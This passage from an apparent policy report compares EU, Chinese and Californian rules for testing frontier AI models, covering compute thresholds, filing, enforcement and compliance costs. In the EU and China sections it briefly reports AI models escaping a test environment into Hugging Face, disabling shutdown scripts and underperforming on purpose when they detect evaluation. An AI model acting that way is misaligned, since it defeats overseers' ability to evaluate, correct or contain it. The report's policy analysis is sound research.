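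Developers may calculate training compute from the model's size and data, as above, or from their hardware. For the hardware method, they multiply the number of chips, the seconds the chips ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.6 x 10^23 FLOP.

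In a 2025 study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues suggest checking a developer's figure by comparing the results of both methods. They also suggest protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters, which could reveal undeclared training runs. Although Heim is a co-author, the study recommends counting all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. Developers now use more compute for later stages and for letting a model reason at length before it answers, so pretraining compute has become a weaker guide to ability. The study notes that much of this is inferred from limited data and informal conversations with employees, because most companies do not disclose how they divide their compute.

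Other firms often modify a model after its release. The European Commission treats such a firm as the developer of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. The limit depends on the original's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the firm cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

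The one-third rule exempts nearly all firms that adapt existing models, and the Commission expects few to exceed it for now. But it also exempts modifications of large open-weight models that use a great deal of compute. The 405-billion-parameter model in the first section took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, so another firm could add about 1.3 x 10^25 before reaching the limit. A firm that trained a model from scratch with that much compute would have to notify the Commission. Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, since removing a model's safeguards can take very little training. The Commission's reasoning implies that the original developer should foresee and assess the effects of smaller changes, but the developer cannot control those changes once the weights are public.

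### Duties without a release licence

Article 55 gives developers of systemic-risk models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack. These duties apply throughout the model's life, which the Commission counts from the start of the large pretraining run. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules unless they pose systemic risk.

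A developer that has notified the Commission and carried out its own tests can release the model without official approval. The AI Office encourages companies to talk to it informally during training, which may expose problems early but gives it no say over release. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 92 lets it do this to check compliance when a company's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission may inspect particular models under this power, whereas an aircraft regulator must examine every new design.

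The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or recall it from the market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than those American officials had under the 2023 order, but a recall can't retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded.

Most of the detail on what counts as a sufficient evaluation is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) rather than in the Act. Signing the Code is voluntary, but signatories accept that they will often need measures at least as good as the state of the art. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they must also report incidents affecting critical infrastructure within two days and keep safety records for at least ten years. A company that does not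 sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information and access. The Code is meant to serve until there are formal European standards. Companies that complied with those standards would be legally presumed to meet the law. The European Parliamentary Research Service noted in October 2026 that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

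### When outsiders must test

As CSIS points out, the AI Act does not require evaluation by third parties. The Code, however, requires its signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess a model for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer does not have to use external evaluators if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

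The exception for comparably safe models avoids a new round of outside tests for every minor update. It is harder to justify for a substantially new model, because outside tests are one of the ways to find out whether the model is as safe as its predecessor. A developer whose own tests missed a new ability might claim the exception for the model that most needed outside testing.

The exception for failed searches responds to a real shortage of evaluators. In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that external evaluation is still developing and that methods may be inconsistent at first, and it promises to take this into account in enforcement. Without the exception, the shortage could delay a release indefinitely, and the Code would unintentionally work as a licensing requirement. But the exception also weakens the incentive to fix the shortage. Companies that offer evaluators little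 time or poor terms will find fewer of them, so the rule's value depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable efforts".

The Code is more demanding about access. Evaluators should be able to examine the model's internal activity and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and to test the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing only the public version may show only that the safeguards worked during the test. The Code doesn't specify what counts as adequate access in practice, and evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Brundage and colleagues found that most outsiders were running black-box tests. If companies apply the Code's access provisions generously, the results should be considerably more informative than those tests provide.

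Under European law, private evaluators do most of the outside testing, and officials evaluate models only in selected cases. Stein and colleagues would give public bodies a larger role. The Code also leaves developers to find their own evaluators, which raises the same concerns about independence as in financial auditing.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not move the date for general-purpose models.

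On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

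An incident in July had already raised doubts about how much the office knew. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had gone beyond a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had existed since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaching it.

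On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was time for AI companies "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to Cornelißen, the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The threat may influence companies that want to keep their European customers. It is less useful against accidents during a company's own tests, where early notice and inspection matter more.

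The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Stein and colleagues roughly estimated that a jurisdiction of this size would need hundreds of staff for inspection. The unit can read reports and investigate a few models closely, but it would struggle to test every model above 10^25 before release, particularly as their number grows.

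### A fixed threshold or a moving one

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would cross the threshold. They started with the world's total compute for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates. They gave three-quarters of the weight to 3.4-fold, from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre investment, and the rest to 6.3-fold, the growth in compute for training well-known models between 2017 and 2023.

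They then assumed that 40 per cent of the total compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. The rest would go into research experiments and running finished models. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern of earlier years, in which models ten times larger together received about 8 to 13 times as much compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest had taken 90 per cent of the training compute. They also assumed how much of each year's compute the largest model would use, and expected more companies to train at that scale.

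The forecast, published in April 2025, was for 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with 90 per cent confidence and a median of 165. There were about 30 at the time of publication. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the forecast was 45 to 148, with a median of 81, compared with two in April 2025. At both thresholds, each year would add more models than the one before.

The AI Office's actual caseload could be smaller or larger than these figures. Some of the models, especially Chinese ones, may never reach the European market, and developers may win exemptions for others. But the data cover only models notable for their cost, use, performance or influence, so the forecast leaves out some less prominent ones. It also omits modified models that could qualify separately. Because the assumptions about growth and spending are uncertain, the upper end of the range is three times the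 lower.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later by a research group that tracks AI trends, used a different method and found similar growth. Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and estimated how many other models would come close to it. It considered Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, the first model in its data above 10^26. It expected around ten such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A constant growth rate between the last two figures would give roughly 110 at the start of 2029, which is within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

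Epoch AI counts each new training run once and ignores later versions based on it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, count as one, because the company made R1 by training V3 further. The Commission likewise treats a developer's later versions as the same model, so 165 models would mean 165 large training runs, but fewer companies, since the leading developers each produce several. But the Act sets no minimum revenue for a covered developer. At the 2023 prices that Anderljung and colleagues used, 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $10 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford, and computing has been getting cheaper. The Commission has promised "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first systemic-risk model, but they must still meet the same duties.

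A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models low enough for an agency to plan its staffing. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. Erben and colleagues similarly advise using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of compute can do.

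A threshold that rises with the largest training run can exempt models that are still dangerous. If 2 x 10^25 FLOP is enough to produce a model that can help with a biological weapon, the danger remains when the largest run reaches 10^27, and by then more developers can afford to build one. A moving threshold would also depend on a figure that the leading company may keep secret, so other developers might not know whether the rule applied to them. It suits a regulator looking for unfamiliar dangers, while a fixed threshold is better for dangers that testers have already linked to a certain level of ability.

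The Act sets a fixed threshold but lets a developer avoid it by showing that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The Commission could decide such cases individually if there were a few dozen models a year. If there were many more, it would probably have to raise the threshold and designate any dangerous models below it. That would shorten the list, but officials would have to find the dangerous models below the threshold without notice from developers.

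## China's tests for public AI services of any size

In China, a chatbot needs a safety assessment and an official filing before it opens to the public, however little computing power its developer used to train it. Seven central government agencies set this requirement in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued in July 2023, three months before Biden's executive order. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the process. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed it, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). That is several times the number of models that Kumar and Manning expect to cross the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

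### Public influence as the trigger

Article 17 of the Measures applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define the phrase, but officials read it broadly enough to include assistants built into phones. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A start-up with a small public chatbot would therefore have to file, but a laboratory that trained the country's largest model only for its own researchers would not.

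Officials can apply this trigger before release, unlike a user count, because a company knows in advance whether it will open a service to the public. But the trigger selects services by their public exposure, regardless of what they can do. This suits harms that grow with the audience, such as rumours and defamation, but it is a poor way to find a model that could help a single user make a weapon.

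The Measures also don't mention publishing model weights. A developer that only posts weights for download is arguably not providing a service, but anyone who uses them to offer a public chatbot in mainland China is. Three leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were released openly, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from this that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in open release.

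### Who files, and where

Chinese lawyers call the procedure "dual filing". A company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, though the second filing counts as complete only at national level (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has filed has the lighter duty of registering with the local office. By the end of October 2026, 955 products had been registered this way. Both kinds of product must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

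Foreign companies file too. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (November 2026) linked to news that Apple had completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies block it. A domestic provider faces warnings and orders to correct the fault, and suspension if it refuses or the case is serious.

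Although Article 17 doesn't state that filing must come before launch, the regime works as pre-release review in practice. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, compares it on that basis with American testing of unreleased models.

The only available figure for how long filing takes comes from Beijing, where city officials announced in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the average to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). Beijing had about 30 per cent of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026), and provinces with less experience may well take longer.

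### Thirty-one risks and 3,000 questions

The tests are in a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025 and adapts a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published in February 2024.

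The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false information. Nine more concern discrimination. The remaining 14 cover commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

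The assessment uses three banks of questions covering every language and medium that the service supports:

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to questions that invite risky ones | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent safe in each check |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
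| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5 per cent refused |

The last test stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics. A specialised model can skip subjects outside its field, but it must then refuse questions about them.

Other requirements apply to the training data and the running service. A company may not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must pass. The company must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. It must also warn users that repeated attempts to enter forbidden content can lead to suspension.

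These numbers make the Chinese test much more definite than anything in the EU's Code of Practice, but they are less strict than they look. The standard fixes the size and coverage of the question banks but not the wording of the questions, so a company can write easy ones. The required 90 per cent is also an average across all the risks. If a bank of 2,000 had the minimum 50 questions on one political risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. The model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5 per cent. That failure rate may be tolerable for offensive answers, but it would not be for working instructions for a pathogen.

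The standard is a reference for companies, regulators and outside evaluators, but after an important update it requires only a new in-house assessment. In September and October 2026, the CAC had more than a thousand services on its list and recorded just one change to an existing filing, which suggests that most updates never go back to the regulator.

### Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks

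None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control. An assessor might stretch "endangering national security" to cover weapons instructions, but the standard does not require experts to judge whether the instructions would work. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, observed that the final 2025 standards addressed only current harms, as the previous year's drafts had.

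Official concern about the other dangers has grown outside the filing process. The CAC has overseen three AI safety frameworks since 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the 2024 framework raised the possibility of a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 framework added "preventing loss of control" as a principle of governance. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also saw growing concern in the 2025 framework about the abuse of open-source models.

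The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats some of this as a present problem. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they detected an evaluation, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It acknowledges that this makes safety evaluations less reliable. The framework would grade risks by how people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely it has spread. Grading by intelligence would be new to a regime built around public influence, and would bring it closer to a capability threshold.

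China's AI safety governance frameworks are guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the regulator is in no hurry to add binding rules after those on generative AI, and is content to exert influence through TC260's annual updates. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk. In July, by contrast, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a new state-led benchmark would address data leaks and hallucinations.

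A company can therefore still meet the 2025 standard without testing for the dangers that the American and British programmes focus on. Some developers run such tests anyway. In August 2026 Z.ai chose to hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

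### Delay and the advantage of size

Filing has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing AI services in large numbers. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports 64 filed services by the end of 2023 and 302 by the end of 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025. New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These figures leave out companies that withdrew, failed or never applied, so they cannot show how many products the process prevented.

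China's two-month review is a substantial delay when developers replace their models so quickly. Carvao quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, as wanting American reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". China's reviewers take longer even though software can score much of their test. Expert tests for biological or cyber risks would probably need more time per model, which is a reason to run them on far fewer models.

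Evidence that the process favours large firms is mostly indirect. The question banks, weekly keyword updates and monitoring staff cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Alibaba. Alibaba's cloud division, Baidu and Huawei's cloud division helped to draft the standard, but so did younger companies such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. Many start-ups avoid the full assessment through a lighter registration for products built on a filed model. The number of registered products rose from 435 to 955 in the first ten months of 2026. But these start-ups depend on the companies that filed the models, which may strengthen the large model developers.

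MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. This makes it hard to argue that the rules have wiped out start-ups in general, but the figure is little evidence of how the rules affect the few that want to train and offer their own model, for which the filing is the main obstacle.

### Workable review or censorship

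Many Chinese experts regard the system as a success. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that they think China has built fairly comprehensive AI governance while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework, and that some ask why Americans should lead the discussion of AI safety. Carvao, who writes for an American audience, thinks both governments want to examine powerful models before release because enforcement afterwards might come too late.

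China's record shows that a government can put more than a thousand services through a standard assessment without halting an industry. It is much less clear whether the assessment makes the services safer, partly because outsiders rarely see the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them. Only nine models had results available by launch (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). The companies may have run other tests privately. The filing system also doesn't catch everything. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the first phase of an enforcement campaign dealt with over 14,000 non-compliant AI products, many times the number on the CAC's lists, though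 these products may have broken rules other than the filing requirement.

Critics can point to the content of the tests. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the draft of a companion standard for training data defines safety to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The question banks go further than a list of banned words could, because a model has to answer questions about China's political system and history without harming the national image. The standard also directs companies to bring answers closer to "mainstream perception". Because a model that refuses to answer these questions would fail the test, a company has to train its model to give acceptable political answers.

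China would censor chatbots even without a filing system. The Measures hold providers responsible, as producers of online content, for what their models generate, and officials can punish them after release. Pre-release review makes this control cheaper for the government, because developers remove the offending material at their own expense before any user sees it.

The wording of the rules best supports the James Madison Institute's warning that a light registration duty in China turned into a licence. "Public opinion properties" can cover almost any popular product. The political risks on the list end with "other content prohibited by laws", so new bans automatically become part of the test. The Measures themselves set no deadline for a decision and no procedure for appeal. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe how policy has moved between control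 and growth since 2017 as China's view of its own technological and economic position has changed. Because the rules are so loose, officials can tighten or relax the review without changing the law.

Carvao advises American lawmakers to confine review to clearly defined high-risk capabilities, with deadlines and rights of appeal. If a statute allowed tests only for biological weapons and cyberattacks, a government would at least have to seek an amendment before it could test for political opinions. A general power to test for threats to "national security" would offer much less protection, because the Chinese standard puts that phrase on the same line as harm to the national image.

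## California's vetoed bill and the argument over start-ups

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. It combined a compute threshold with a dollar threshold so that its duties would fall only on companies training very expensive models. Many start-up founders and their investors fought it anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill's thresholds were exact enough to check both sides' claims about innovation against them.

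### Thresholds, duties and penalties

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 x 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute figures every year. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency could not change the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

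The dollar condition was the harder of the two to meet. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, so $100 million would have bought roughly 1.4 x 10^26. They also report that the amount of machine-learning computation a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a developer in 2028 could have used more than 5 x 10^26 FLOP without reaching $100 million. The amount of computation needed to meet the dollar condition would therefore have risen each year, which would have protected smaller companies but also exempted larger and more capable models.

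The bill would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut down the training and every copy the developer controlled, and publish a safety and security protocol that included its testing procedure. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes committed by a model with little human oversight; and other harms of comparable severity.

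Under the bill, developers would have tested their own models and decided whether to release them, without government testing or approval. The bill would have required a private auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer of the developer to sign a statement for the state's attorney general. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

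The attorney general could have sued for a penalty if a violation caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction before anyone was hurt. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

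CSIS thinks the bill went much further than the EU's AI Act, whose negotiators never considered a mandatory shutdown power or duties for computing providers. But the bill's threshold was at least ten times as high as the EU's.

### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Supporters thought the bill mostly required what careful developers were already doing. In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's backers pointed to the safety commitments that leading companies had made to the White House, and expected the vast majority of start-ups to have few or no new duties. California Compute, a website that defends the bill, quotes a letter in which the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined current and former employees of AI companies in urging Newsom to sign. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Elon Musk also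 supported the bill, and that it passed the state Assembly by 49 votes to 15.

Anthropic's support was more hesitant. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. The company valued the bill's requirement that developers be honest about their safety protocols, because nothing then prevented a developer from misleading the public about its test results. Amendments had removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic still worried that regulators could overreach through injunctions and binding rules for auditors. It thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because supporters had been slow to take unnecessary burdens seriously.

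Most other large developers opposed it. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) quotes Meta's warning that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California". OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, also criticised the bill. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote that the August amendments had left substantial problems in the bill's basic design.

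Investors presented the bill as a threat to start-ups. The start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders signed a letter attacking its vague language. Y Combinator also said the bill could hold back open-source AI and undermine competition, as Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported. The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) predicted severe unintended consequences. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which managed investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made the most detailed case against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* notes that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also owned stakes in OpenAI, so they had interests to protect besides those of small firms.

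Some of Andreessen Horowitz's objections do not fit the bill that passed. The firm wrote on 2 August, when the bill still required company officers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. The legislature later dropped that clause. The firm also warned that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model. Under the final text, a company that modified a model had a developer's duties only if it crossed both fine-tuning thresholds. To argue that coverage would spread quickly, the firm counted three existing models above 3 x 10^25 operations, but that figure applied only to further training of a model already above 10^26, a level virtually no model had reached.

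The letter's point about money is stronger. Many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, enough to cross the threshold with a single large training run.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave a different reason. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not people were using the model in a risky setting. He agreed that California should act before a catastrophe, and accepted that it might have to act alone.

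Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. That is a good reason to add a power to designate smaller models, as the EU has done, but a poor reason for a veto, which left the large models uncovered too. California Compute makes this point and adds that the state could have passed the bill and widened it later. Widening it would have put duties on the smaller developers other opponents wanted to spare, so a legislature could not fully satisfy both objections. Rules based on use also face the objection Senator Hirono raised to IBM's proposal in 2023, that one general-purpose model can serve both harmless and harmful ends.

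### What testing costs

The bill never took effect, so nobody could measure its costs, but there are estimates for similar rules. The Future Society, a non-profit that favours regulation, estimated the cost of the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation, in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The analysis assumed that each model would require five extra employees on San Francisco salaries for three months, and longer for larger models. It also included the cost of an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the total was about €820,000, or 1.34 per cent of the investment needed to build it. For 10^26 FLOP, it was about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent.

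The percentage for the larger model is misleadingly low because it is a share of an investment of nearly €2 billion, most of it for computer hardware that a company can reuse for other models. The same compliance work would cost about 2 per cent of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler give for renting the computing. The compliance estimate also leaves out delay and the red-teaming that developers already did.

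Outside audits that verify more cost more. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that a limited audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. In such an audit, the auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. An audit in which they gather most of the evidence themselves might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access might cost several million dollars a year.

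Rinehart (2025), a critic of such laws, asked several chatbots to read a draft of New York's RAISE Act, which resembled SB 1047, and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The answers, reported in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He took the wide range as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable. A chatbot's guess is weak evidence, and AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance estimates in general notoriously unreliable. But even the highest estimate is rather low, at less than a year and a half of work for one full-time employee.

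Opponents of regulation can find much higher percentages, but they apply to a different kind of product. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a European Commission estimate that the AI Act would add 6 to 10 per cent to investment in high-risk systems, and a study for the Commission that put the added cost as high as 17 per cent of development costs. High-risk systems include software for hiring and lending, which may cost little to build, so a fixed compliance cost can be a large share of the total.

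A developer's own costs for a $100 million training run might look like this if it used the more expensive estimates. The example assumes $1.10 to the euro and lawyers at $300 an hour:

| Item | Source of the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five extra staff for just over five months | The Future Society | $0.7 million |
| Outside audit based mainly on direct evidence | Brundage and colleagues | $1.0 million |
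| Documentation and quality management | The Future Society | $0.4 million |
| 2,810 hours of legal and compliance work | Rinehart, at $300 an hour | $0.8 million |
| Total | | $2.9 million |

The total is 2.9 per cent of the cost of the run and probably counts some paperwork twice. The same package would take 58 per cent of a start-up's annual budget of $5 million. SB 1047 would not have imposed it on that start-up, which would need its entire budget for 20 years to pay for a covered model. But if the legislature had set the threshold at $10 million, the package would have cost 29 per cent as much as the smallest covered run. Keeping that share to 10 per cent or less would require a threshold of at least $29 million.

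These costs may fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) argues that AI systems will plausibly be able to do many compliance tasks cheaply and on their own, which would ease the trade-off between safety and innovation. Savings are most likely in documentation and legal work. Audits are harder to automate because they must be independent of the developer, particularly if the model that would do the audit is also the one being audited.

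### Delay, future rules and open weights

A delay can cost far more than the tests. If a model earns $300 million in the year before a better one replaces it, each month of delay costs about $25 million in sales, more than eight times the cost of the package above. SB 1047 set no waiting period, and a developer could have run many of the tests while finishing the model. But until courts decided what the bill meant by "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk," a company's lawyers might have advised it to delay release until it had more evidence. More detailed rules would have reduced that uncertainty, but Anthropic preferred a flexible standard because the best testing methods were still changing.

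Investors also worry about duties that a start-up does not have yet. They fund it for what it might become, so a rule for large developers can affect its value years before it applies. Andreessen Horowitz feared that regulators would gradually extend the thresholds to start-ups. The final bill limited this risk by fixing the dollar amounts in the statute and requiring a nine-member board to approve any change to the compute thresholds, though a later legislature could have amended both. A start-up that hoped to train a $100 million model would have had much more reason to plan for the bill than one that built applications.

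Firms that built products on other companies' models had no duties under the bill unless they crossed the fine-tuning thresholds. The bill also protected them by voiding any contract in which a developer shifted its liability to customers. Their main risk was losing access to the underlying model. Andreessen Horowitz warned that a start-up's product could stop working if the attorney general had that model shut down.

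The bill would have been hardest on developers that publish their models' weights. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether modified copies could cause critical harm. Because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, an open-weight developer would have had to judge the model almost entirely on its underlying abilities. The bill made some allowance for open release by applying the shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control. Read literally, its definition of a modified copy also excluded any copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less. This would have spared open-weight developers much of the responsibility for cheap modifications, including those that remove safeguards.

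If a company such as Meta had kept its largest models closed to avoid liability, start-ups would have had to pay for access or use weaker open models. This was probably the most plausible way for SB 1047 to harm small firms, and none of the estimates above includes it. The harm would have been limited to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so start-ups could have kept using the many smaller open models. If a very large model could help someone kill thousands of people, the bill was meant to keep its weights from being released.

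### Evidence from apps and medical devices

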